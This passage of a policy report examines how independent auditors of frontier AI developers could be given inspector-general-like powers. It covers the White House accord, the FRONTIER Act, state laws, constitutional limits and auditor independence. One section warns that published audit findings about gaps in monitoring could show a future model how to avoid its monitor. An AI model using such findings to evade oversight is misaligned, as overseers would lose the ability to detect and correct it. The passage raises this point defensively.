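The bill may never become law. Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation, which Trump opposed, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations in an earlier House task force report. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

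### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord's four layers. Each company will:

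- run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use
- empower an internal team to make sure those controls work and that problems get fixed
- "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports.

The internal team resembles internal audit, except that it must both check the controls and make sure someone repairs them. If its own staff make the repairs, they will later be checking their own work, like an IG who helps to run a programme.

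The accord set no dates. The administration's AI task force, which adopted its charter in October according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, agreed some with the companies on 3 December. The chair of the task force is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give these deadlines:

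| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan for putting technical controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for its board's independent committee to meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

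All five items are voluntary. The last is weaker than the others because the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting. As Stan points out, there is a deadline for the companies to hire their auditors but none for the auditors to finish.

### What the accord leaves open

The companies have not publicly agreed what makes an auditor independent, which records an auditor may see, or whether anyone outside the company will receive the results. It is also unclear who decides whether a company's minimum standards are high enough. The accord in effect allows "an auditor or evaluator", so a company that already works with METR or a similar group could perhaps meet the December deadline by extending that arrangement.

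The September text describes an auditor who assesses whether a company's controls work, but the White House's December statement instead describes someone hired "to monitor model safety". Assessing controls requires access to staff, logs and decisions, whereas a company could interpret monitoring model safety as more model testing.

Nobody has announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding". He also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but none of the four layers gives one company a role in checking another.

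By signing, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly accepted that audit findings should go to their boards and that the companies should fix problems, but not that a bad audit could lead an outsider to delay or withdraw a model. The accord says that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Amodei told reporters after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Anthropic has separately promised to let embedded evaluators publish their findings, which would add publicity but would not by itself oblige the company to change its plans.

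### Which parts of an Inspector General are here?

| Instrument | Features it shares with an IG | Features it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Right to records and systems; direct reports to a public official; published findings; follow-up on advice | Direct reports to Congress; subpoenas; confidential channel for staff |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Right to records and systems; published findings | Direct reports to a public official; continuing presence |
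| Illinois SB 315 | Access rules set by law; published results | Permanent office inside the company |
| California SB 53 | Protection for whistleblowers; incident reports to a public body | An auditor |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Professional requirements for auditors | Any duty on developers to accept an audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | None yet | An auditor, until legislators act on the study |
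| EU code | Assurance from inside the company; outside testing | Direct reports from the auditor to the AI Office |
| White House accord | A permanent internal team; outside assessment | Legal force; guaranteed access; outside reporting; publication |

The FRONTIER Act's IVO comes closest, though it surprisingly lacks a channel for staff. The bill would let any member of the public report a serious incident to the Commerce Department in confidence, but it does not forbid a company to punish an employee who does so or who talks to the IVO. SB 53 protects some of those employees but does not give them an auditor to talk to.

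The bill also does not prevent a developer from replacing an IVO after a critical report, whereas even a designated federal entity must notify Congress before removing its IG.

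## Which legal powers of the watchdogs would not carry over to a private company?

Hardly any of an IG's powers would carry over to a private company without new law, because nearly all of them depend on the audited body being part of the government. Congress could recreate most of them, but a company has rights against the government that an agency lacks. Congress has also lost most of its ability to protect a federal regulator from the President.

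| Power | What it rests on in government | What stands in the way at a company |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to a second authority | Congress funds the agency and can summon its head | The board answers only to shareholders |
| Access to records | The records already belong to the government | The Fourth Amendment, trade secrets, lawyer-client privilege |
| A place in the building | The agency must provide office space | The company's right to keep people out |
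| Publication | A statutory duty to publish, with exceptions for legal secrets | Trade secrets, and the danger of leaks |
| Confidential informants | Laws protecting federal employees | Confidentiality agreements and narrow whistleblower laws |
| Public office | A statute creates the post | The President's removal power, or limits on giving public power to private parties |

### Who would be the second authority?

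The 1978 Act, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, requires an IG to keep the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems. Agency heads take this seriously because Congress funds their agencies, can call them to hearings and can rewrite the laws that created those agencies. Amtrak agreed on proper working rules with its IG only after Congress withheld part of its subsidy.

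Only a company's shareholders can replace its board, and they may prefer to keep safety problems private. News that a model is unsafe could lower the value of their shares, while much of the harm from the model would fall on other people. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Under Delaware law, though, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue directors for neglecting that duty, so the people a model might hurt cannot sue to enforce it.

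Securities law contains a small version of dual reporting that Congress could copy. Since 1995, an accounting firm that finds a serious illegal act at a listed company has had to tell the board if management has not dealt with it. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the accountants receive no proof that it did, they must send the Commission their own report within another day, even if they resign. This process resembles the seven-day letter, but it is faster and provides a remedy if the board fails to report. It covers only illegal acts that matter to the company's accounts, so a reckless but lawful release of a model would not trigger it.

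The FRONTIER Act would have IVOs report to the Commerce Department, but the department does not fund AI developers, so it would have to use fines and emergency orders to pressure them. Congress can also subpoena a company's executives when gathering information for legislation, but that depends on a committee staying interested. The GAO's team at the National Security Agency ran out of work because no committee was interested.

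### Records that belong to the company

When an IG reads an agency's files, one part of the government is examining another's papers, but a developer's files belong to the developer. The Fourth Amendment protects the "papers, and effects" of businesses as well as individuals from unreasonable searches. Congress could not avoid this limit simply by using a private auditor. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied the Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, because the government was so involved in bringing about the tests.

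The leading modern case is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotel operators to record their guests' details and show the register to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused could face six months in jail. The Supreme Court struck down the duty to show the register on demand. The city could still require hotels to keep registers, but an operator had to have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker without first being penalized. Otherwise, the Court pointed out, police could search a hotel ten times a day for three months, find nothing, and still arrest an owner who refused the next search.

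There is an exception for "closely regulated" industries, where a business owner can expect officials to turn up. The Court said in *Patel* that it had recognised only four in 45 years: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. Even in such an industry, an inspection without a warrant must meet three conditions, which come from the junkyard case, *New York v. Burger* (1987):

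- The government has a substantial interest behind the regulations.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulations work.
- The law limits when and how inspectors may search, so that it does the job a warrant would do.

Courts still apply the exception to the closely regulated industries it first covered. The Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, relied on *Burger* in August when it rejected a dissenting judge's view that a California law allowed unlimited searches of gun dealers who work from home. But courts are wary of adding industries. In Kansas, a man whose business was covered by the state's law on pet animals challenged a rule requiring him to make his premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. The Tenth Circuit (2024) sent the case back for a lower court to determine whether the business was closely regulated.

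AI developers might one day qualify for the exception. The Court stressed that hotels, unlike mines, pose no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", and a frontier developer would find it hard to claim that about its models. But the industry has almost no history of close regulation, and a new inspection law cannot create that history by itself, or every such law would justify its own inspections. Drafters would therefore be unwise to rely on the exception.

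They do not need it for ordinary access. An official can usually send a company an administrative subpoena, a written demand that requires no evidence of wrongdoing, and the company can ask a judge to cancel or narrow it before any penalty applies. The Court cited a 2002 count of about 335 federal powers to issue such subpoenas. IGs already use these subpoenas on contractors. A statute could therefore give AI auditors a right to records, as long as a developer could contest a demand before being fined.

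The auditor would lose an IG's speed, since a developer could spend weeks disputing a subpoena while its logs expired. In *Patel* the Court suggested that officers facing this problem could get a warrant without telling the hotel owner, or guard the register until the hearing. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to preserve logs from the moment a demand arrives. Surprise inspections, which *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for its highest level of assurance, would probably need a warrant unless the developer had agreed to them in advance.

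### Would the government have to pay for the desk?

An embedded evaluator needs to be on the premises for months, and property law treats that differently from a request for documents. California once allowed union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, to talk to workers. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held six to three that this access was a taking of property, even though the organisers came and went. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay for property it takes.

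Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, feared for ordinary inspections, from food plants to preschools, according to the Lewis & Clark Law School blog. The majority replied with limits on its rule. OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* lists three:

- An isolated trespass is not a taking.
- Nor is access that long-standing property law already allowed.
- The government may ask for access in return for a benefit, if the access is closely related to the purpose of the regulation and roughly proportionate to it.

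The last limit would matter most for AI. *A New Test Or Merely A New Name For Some Regulatory Takings?*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, quotes the Court's view that these tests "should not be difficult to satisfy" when the benefit is a permit, licence or registration and the access is for reasonable safety inspections. Frontier developers currently have no federal licence, so they would be giving up access without receiving a benefit, though a registration scheme or a federal contract could provide one.

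A licence would bring its own legal disputes. In the Kansas case, the Tenth Circuit also revived a claim that the state may not make a licence depend on giving up Fourth Amendment rights, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center. Developers could also argue that licensing the release of a model restricts speech. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), courts would probably accept preventing AI risks as an interest important enough to justify regulation under the middle of three levels of scrutiny. The paper adds that under the strictest level, some judges would find loss of control too abstract, though help with biological weapons would be easier to compare with dangers that courts already recognise.

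*Cedar Point* seems a smaller obstacle than the Fourth Amendment. The Takings Clause requires the government to pay for access but doesn't forbid it, and space for a few desks is worth little to a company spending billions on computing. Much of the work could also be done remotely, without physically occupying the company's property. Information the evaluator might reveal could cost the company more than the loss of space.

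### Trade secrets are property too

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be private property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data to get pesticides approved. If the company had submitted data while the law promised to keep it secret, the agency could not use that data to approve competitors' products without compensation.

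Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* why AI developers are likely to use this argument. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, have no human author, so copyright probably does not cover them. Patents suit a definable invention better than a long series of small improvements in data and technique. That often leaves trade secrecy as the only protection, and it ends once the secret becomes public.

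In December 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish high-level information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly. The case was on appeal in July, when the Knight Institute at Columbia University filed a brief arguing for more transparency (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). A developer would have a stronger case against a law that demanded more detail.

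A developer keeps its trade secrets when it shows its training methods to an auditor who must keep them confidential. Compelled access is therefore much easier to defend legally than compelled publication, and a public report that described failures without explaining the technique would carry little risk. Musser knows of only one case in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. It concerned the ingredients of tobacco products in Massachusetts, and the two judges in the majority could not agree on the reason.

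One problem with the Massachusetts law was that it gave the companies no way to claim compensation. Monsanto, by contrast, had to go to arbitration first, and Musser recommends the same for AI. Musser also suggests that a regulator decline to promise secrecy, which might defeat a later claim for compensation. That could suit a regulator that wants to publish, but it seems a poor choice for an auditor, because engineers who expect their answers to become public will give shorter ones.

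### What the company told its lawyers

Lawyer-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers if they were made to get legal advice. In 1981 the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* that this includes what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers during an internal investigation. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an auditor could still ask an engineer what happened, but the company could withhold what the engineer told the lawyers.

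This may matter most after an accident, when the best evidence is often the company's own inquiry. The Tennessee Valley Authority had its lawyers commission the study of its coal ash spill. Companies do the same after computer break-ins, though this does not always keep the report confidential. In 2020 a court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons.

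Even a company willing to share privileged material with an auditor has good reason not to, because in most federal courts, showing it to one outsider gives up the privilege against everyone, including people suing the company. An agency lawyer who shows a memo to the agency's IG runs much less risk of losing the privilege, because the IG is part of the same government.

Congress lets banks give privileged material to their federal supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. It could do the same for developers that share material with AI auditors. The rule would remove a developer's best excuse for withholding privileged material, though it would not force the developer to disclose anything. An auditor should also be able to insist that someone record the facts of an incident in a document that the lawyers do not control.

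### When the audit file is dangerous

A thorough audit of a frontier developer would be harder to publish than most IG reports because some of its findings could help others evade or attack the developer's systems. If auditors report that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of behaviour, an attacker, or a future model trained on the report, learns how to avoid the monitor. Musser thinks even a general account of where a developer collects its data could help someone plant material there to corrupt a model.

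The private file is a bigger target than the public report because it would bring together information about a developer's weaknesses that the developer keeps in many places. An audit firm that worked for several developers would hold this information for all of them.

Federal auditors, like other government employees, can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year if they improperly reveal a company's trade secrets. Private auditors are not government employees and would mainly be bound by contract, which is little use once the information is out. Congress could extend the criminal penalty to licensed auditors and set minimum security standards for them.

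Separating the evidence from the findings would also help. The most sensitive evidence could stay on the developer's premises, while the auditor kept a digital fingerprint of each file to show later that nobody had altered it. A public official could receive the full findings, and the public could receive a version without the dangerous details. Somebody outside the company has to be able to compare the two versions, as the Commerce Department could under the FRONTIER Act.

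### What may an employee tell an auditor?

Federal employees have legal protection when they complain to an IG. Staff at a private company usually sign confidentiality agreements, some of which have covered much more than trade secrets. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the demand after press reports.

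California's SB 53 now overrides such agreements, but only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop these employees reporting, or retaliate when they do, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. Larger developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and normally brief officers and directors every quarter.

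SB 53 protects employees' reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list private outside auditors as recipients. It also does not protect contractors, or an engineer outside the safety teams who notices a problem. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly when they report a breach of the law.

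Federal protection is a patchwork:

| Rule | Whom it helps | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | Anyone who gives a trade secret to an official or a lawyer in confidence | Only to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law |
| Securities and Exchange Commission rule | Anyone whose confidentiality agreement would stop them contacting the Commission | Only for possible breaches of securities law |
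| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Employees of listed companies | Mainly fraud |
| Defence contractor whistleblower law | Employees of the Defense Department's contractors | Only while the company has such a contract |

The contractor law may be the most useful. It protects an employee who reports a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and its wording does not require the danger to arise from the contract. The employee may go to a member of Congress, an IG or the GAO, and the Defense Department's IG investigates complaints of retaliation. An employee of an AI developer with a defence contract may therefore already be able to report such a danger to an inspector general.

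None of these laws clearly protects someone who tells a private auditor about a danger that breaks no law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who report serious public dangers, even if no law forbids them, and would bar employers from using contracts to waive those rights. Congress does not appear to have passed it. This gap is one of the easier ones to fill. A statute could add licensed auditors to the list of people who may receive a protected report and void any contrary agreement.

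### What *Trump v. Slaughter* did to independent regulators

An auditor also needs a legal status. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court largely ruled out the obvious one, that of a federal official whom the President can dismiss only for a good reason.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump did not claim any of these grounds and told the commissioners that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

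In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the President and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC members from dismissal at will. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, that officials who use it do so on the President's behalf, and that the President can answer for them only if free to dismiss them. He wrote that any agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates businesses, imposes penalties and sues, so its members use executive power.

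A federal AI inspectorate that could fine developers or halt a model would fit that description, so the President could fire its head at will. Congress could still create the inspectorate and require the Senate to confirm its head. But the head would know that the President could fire them immediately over an audit that embarrassed a company the President favoured or was too lenient on one the President disliked.

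Some protections against removal survive. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court sided with Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the vote was 5–4 and Cook keeps her post while the litigation continues. The majority relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the first national banks and has no equivalent for an AI regulator.

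The law is less clear for lower-ranking officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court did not decide whether Congress may still protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head. If the Secretary of Commerce appointed an auditor and could dismiss them only for cause, that protection might survive a legal challenge. Relying on it would be risky, and the President could still dismiss a Secretary who refused to act against the auditor.

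The Court also did not rule on the requirement that a President give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an IG. But Roberts wrote that Congress has no more control over the removal power than over the pardon power, and a President's lawyers could cite this to argue that even a month's delay is unconstitutional.

Congress can try to restrain a President in other ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that includes a member of the other party, before a commission can act. That is a real check on the President at most regulators, but it could backfire at an AI inspectorate. A President who dismissed enough commissioners would leave the inspectorate unable to act, which might benefit a developer under investigation.

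The President cannot remove state officials, so Illinois or California could give a state AI auditor a fixed term and protection from dismissal, as far as its own constitution allows. The Fourth Amendment would still apply, as would any federal law that overrode state audits.

### Giving public power to a private auditor

If a federal official is too exposed to the President, Congress could use a private auditor, whom the President cannot dismiss, but this raises an older constitutional problem. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry, holding that private parties may not have that sort of power over others. Four years later the Court accepted a revised coal law because the private bodies could only propose prices and a public commission decided.

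The Supreme Court still distinguishes, roughly, between a private company advising an agency and making decisions for it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy whose finances a private company helps to calculate, because the company only advises the Federal Communications Commission, which makes the decisions.

It is less clear whether a private body may investigate. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to regulate safety and doping in horse racing under the FTC's supervision. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against its enforcement powers in 2024 because the authority decided whom to investigate, whose records to demand and whom to punish, and the FTC could step in only afterwards. Other appeals courts had been more favourable to the authority, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the appeals courts to reconsider.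 A private AI auditor with its own power to compel evidence might face the same objection.

### Does an advisory auditor avoid both problems?

The powers to examine, report and recommend would mostly carry over to a private auditor. Private accountants have audited listed companies under federal law since the 1930s, and this has not made them federal officers. They give an opinion, and the Securities and Exchange Commission decides whether to act on it. An IVO would have much the same relationship with the Secretary of Commerce.

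Such an auditor could exceed what the law allows a private company to do if it had a veto over releases or the power to compel access to records. If a law barred developers from releasing a model without an auditor's approval, the auditor would in effect make the decision, and Congress would need to let a public official overrule the auditor. A demand for records has little force without a penalty, so a public official or a court should decide whether to enforce it. That would also give the developer the hearing that *Patel* requires, so one procedure could meet both objections.

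An advisory auditor could instead work for Congress, as the GAO does. In *Slaughter* the Court said that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". It cited an earlier distinction between suing people, which is an executive function, and gathering information to help Congress legislate. A congressional AI auditor could therefore have a long term that no President could cut short, but under *Bowsher v. Synar* it could not give a developer orders.

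A congressional auditor would have the most trouble getting access to companies' records. The Court in *Slaughter* listed investigating businesses for breaches of the law among the FTC's executive powers. The auditor would be legally safest if it collected information for legislation and left enforcement to others, but a developer would probably still argue that forcing a private company to open its files is executive work. The GAO has never had to settle the point because it usually sees companies' records through contracts they have signed. A congressional auditor might do best to read the reports that private auditors send to the Commerce Department and, when something looks wrong, have a committee call in the developer's executives.

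Both versions keep the President from controlling the auditor's opinion, but neither prevents political pressure afterwards. The President can dismiss the Secretary who receives the warning, and the Secretary's department would issue and withdraw the private auditors' licences. An administration that wanted auditors to say less could threaten their licences without dismissing anyone.

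## Who would appoint, pay and dismiss an AI developer's auditor?

A developer that dislikes a private auditor's report can get rid of the auditor by letting the contract run out. Congress divided the powers to appoint, pay and dismiss the larger agencies' IGs between the President and itself, which kept those powers from the agency head. To divide them at a company, somebody other than management would have to hold at least some of them.

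| Who appoints the auditor | Who can end the appointment | Whom the auditor has most reason to fear |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Management | The executives under audit |
| An independent committee of the board | The committee, or a board that replaces its members | The directors, when a finding embarrasses all of them |
| A trust such as Anthropic's | The trustees, if the rules give them that power | Whoever can change the rules |
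| A licensing agency | The agency and, if it may choose among licensed auditors, the developer | Officials and the client |
| A court | The judge | The judge |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer, if it fears losing the developer's business |

Appointment by a court gives an auditor the firmest protection from dismissal. Apple asked the judge in its e-book case to remove Michael Bromwich as its monitor, and she refused. But a judge can appoint a monitor only once there is a case to decide, which is too late if the aim is to prevent an accident.

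Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors at each listed company must hire, pay and oversee the accountants who audit the company's finances. A company that dismisses its accountants must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with them. It must also ask them for a letter saying whether they agree with what it reported. This doesn't prevent the dismissal, but it lets the accountants dispute the company's version in public. No such rule covers AI safety auditors, and it would be easy to copy.

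The White House accord sends auditors' findings to a board committee but does not say who in the company should choose the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also fails to explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its safety controls assessed by the firm that designed them. The objection is correct, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do the work.

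### Can a company tie its own hands?

An auditor on the company's staff needs protection from the chief executive. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024), a Lawfare article written after the veto of SB 1047, argues that developers could provide this protection themselves. Its main example is OpenAI, where one team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to executives and the board. The chief executive chose the group's members after consulting the board, the membership rotated every year, and OpenAI's published framework protected nobody from dismissal. The board therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees for the information it needed to check the chief executive.

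Caputo proposes that the board ratify these appointments and that the company restrict dismissals and give its safety teams a dedicated budget that does not depend on its growth. Caputo bases the proposal on independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Supreme Court has since removed FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal in *Trump v. Slaughter*, but its reasoning concerned the President's constitutional powers, so a company may still limit its chief executive's powers in this way.

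OpenAI's board crisis is a more serious problem for the proposal. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote on its members. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them. A protected auditor at OpenAI would have depended on those directors to enforce the protection.

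Caputo accepts that institutions alone might not be enough, and wants outside regulation too. The crisis is an imperfect test, though, because dismissing a popular chief executive is far more drastic than filing a critical report. Employees who would resign over such a dismissal might barely notice a report. Protecting an auditor from dismissal could still help in ordinary disputes, which are presumably much more common.

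The protection would also have to survive if the people who granted it changed their minds. A Delaware company can usually amend its charter with the approval of its board and a majority of the shareholders' votes. Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026 and adopted a new one for its flotation in November. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), one share held by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote. The board and the founders could therefore probably repeal an ordinary charter protection for auditors without the support of any other shareholder.

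A charter can make a protection harder to repeal by requiring another party's consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post about the company's charter before its flotation, reports that nobody could convert the Long-Term Benefit Trust's special stock into ordinary shares unless the Trust agreed. A similar rule could protect an auditor's tenure, provided that whoever must consent is independent of management.

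### How much could Anthropic's Trust protect an auditor?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most developed candidate at any frontier developer for the role of choosing an auditor. It elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. Its four current trustees include the head of a global health charity and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A fifth seat is empty. The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That may matter less if the Trust chooses auditors than if it judges models itself.

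The Trust already has some say over outside reviewers. Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lets the company select the reviewers of its risk reports, but it must consult the board and get the Trust's approval. The Trust can also request a review. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue. The reviewers and their superiors may not have family, romantic or housemate relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers may publish criticism of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't disclose its confidential information.

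These rules are much better than the accord's, but they are less secure than they look. Anthropic gave the Trust its power of approval on 29 April 2026 by updating the policy. The board could remove that power the same way, because it must consult the Trust before changing the policy but does not need its consent. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The rules on selecting reviewers do not require Anthropic to get the Trust's approval before dropping one. Unless the Trust asks for a review, Anthropic must obtain one only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate or greatly speed up AI research.

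The Trust could respond to a hostile board by replacing the directors it elects. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Trust has no authority over day-to-day management. It could therefore choose an auditor but could not order an engineer to give the auditor access to the files.

The Trust's decisions may not be final either. Mowshowitz reads the stock market filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. The agreement that sets these terms was still unpublished in early October 2026, according to loops. If something like the failsafe survives, the Trust could protect an auditor from an angry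 executive, but perhaps not when founders, staff and investors all want the auditor gone. Staff and investors united in much the same way at OpenAI in 2023.

### Does it matter who pays?

The usual objection to private auditors is that companies choose and pay them, so the auditors learn to be lenient. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this case against the IVOs in the FRONTIER Act and similar proposals. Supporters of IVOs say that competition will keep them rigorous, but their customers are the developers, who may prefer a certificate that is easy to get.

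Credit ratings are the standard warning against letting companies pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling complicated bundles of debt paid the agencies that rated them. By the end of that year, the agencies had downgraded about 80 per cent of the bundles they had given their top rating. The downgrades suggest that payment made the agencies lenient, but honest agencies that failed to foresee the fall in house prices would also have had to downgrade many of the bundles.

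A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence. Factories there had to have their pollution audited, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. The sample had 473 plants, and 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, reports that 233 of them went into the new system. It changed four things:

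- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the cost of measuring pollution and left a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and the share of plants that falsely passed dropped sharply. Most importantly, the plants also polluted less.

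The experiment changed all four things together, so its results can't separate the effect of changing who paid from the effect of fearing a repeat measurement. A second visitor can also check a pollution reading against a correct value, which isn't possible for an AI auditor's opinion that a model's benefits outweigh its risks. Repeat checks would still suit narrower questions, such as whether a monitoring system catches a planted violation.

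Few AI assessors can afford to lose a large client. Tech Policy Press calls their funding "brittle and unsustainable", because many are small and can easily come to depend on the companies they assess. METR avoids this by refusing developers' money, though it accepts free access to their models.

### The threat of losing a licence

Fathom, a non-profit that helped develop the IVO model and campaigns for it, replies that the government could revoke an IVO's licence if its work is inadequate. IVOs would compete to find better methods of meeting a standard set by the government. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and it takes no corporate money, so it is not speaking for developers, but it is defending its own idea.

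The threat of revocation would probably deter an IVO from approving whatever its clients submitted. It would do less to prevent mild leniency, since a developer could still pick the least demanding licensed IVO. The Commerce Department might also hesitate to shut down one of only two or three IVOs, because its clients would have nobody else to hire. Connecticut will soon have some experience of a small market. LawAI reports that a law the state enacted in spring 2026 sets up a pilot with up to five approved IVOs, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court. That benefit gives companies more reason to seek a certificate, and so more reason to choose a lenient IVO.

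The U.S. House of Representatives bill has separate independence rules for its two kinds of audit:

| Rule in the FRONTIER Act | Annual auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The Commerce Department must write conflict-of-interest rules |
| Pay that depends on the result | Banned | No ban in the bill itself |
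| Disclosure | The report must list conflicts of interest | IVOs must report their funding and revenue sources |
| Loss of independence | No licence to lose | The department must revoke the licence |

The explicit ban on paying for results covers only the annual auditor, which is odd because the IVO has the more subjective job. The department could extend the ban to IVOs by regulation. It could also limit the share of an IVO's income that comes from one client, which the bill does not do. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors face financial restrictions and disclose their conflicts, according to a summary of the paper.

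One clause would let the department order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which could work rather like Gujarat's repeat measurements. If the department regularly assigned these assessments to a second IVO and picked the cases at random, a lenient IVO would run a real risk of exposure. The bill allows regular, random checks by a second IVO but does not require them.

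According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, OpenAI has proposed a weaker arrangement in which developers would hire their own auditors, without the licences or the rules on financial independence that Fathom favours.

### Random assignment, a levy or public money

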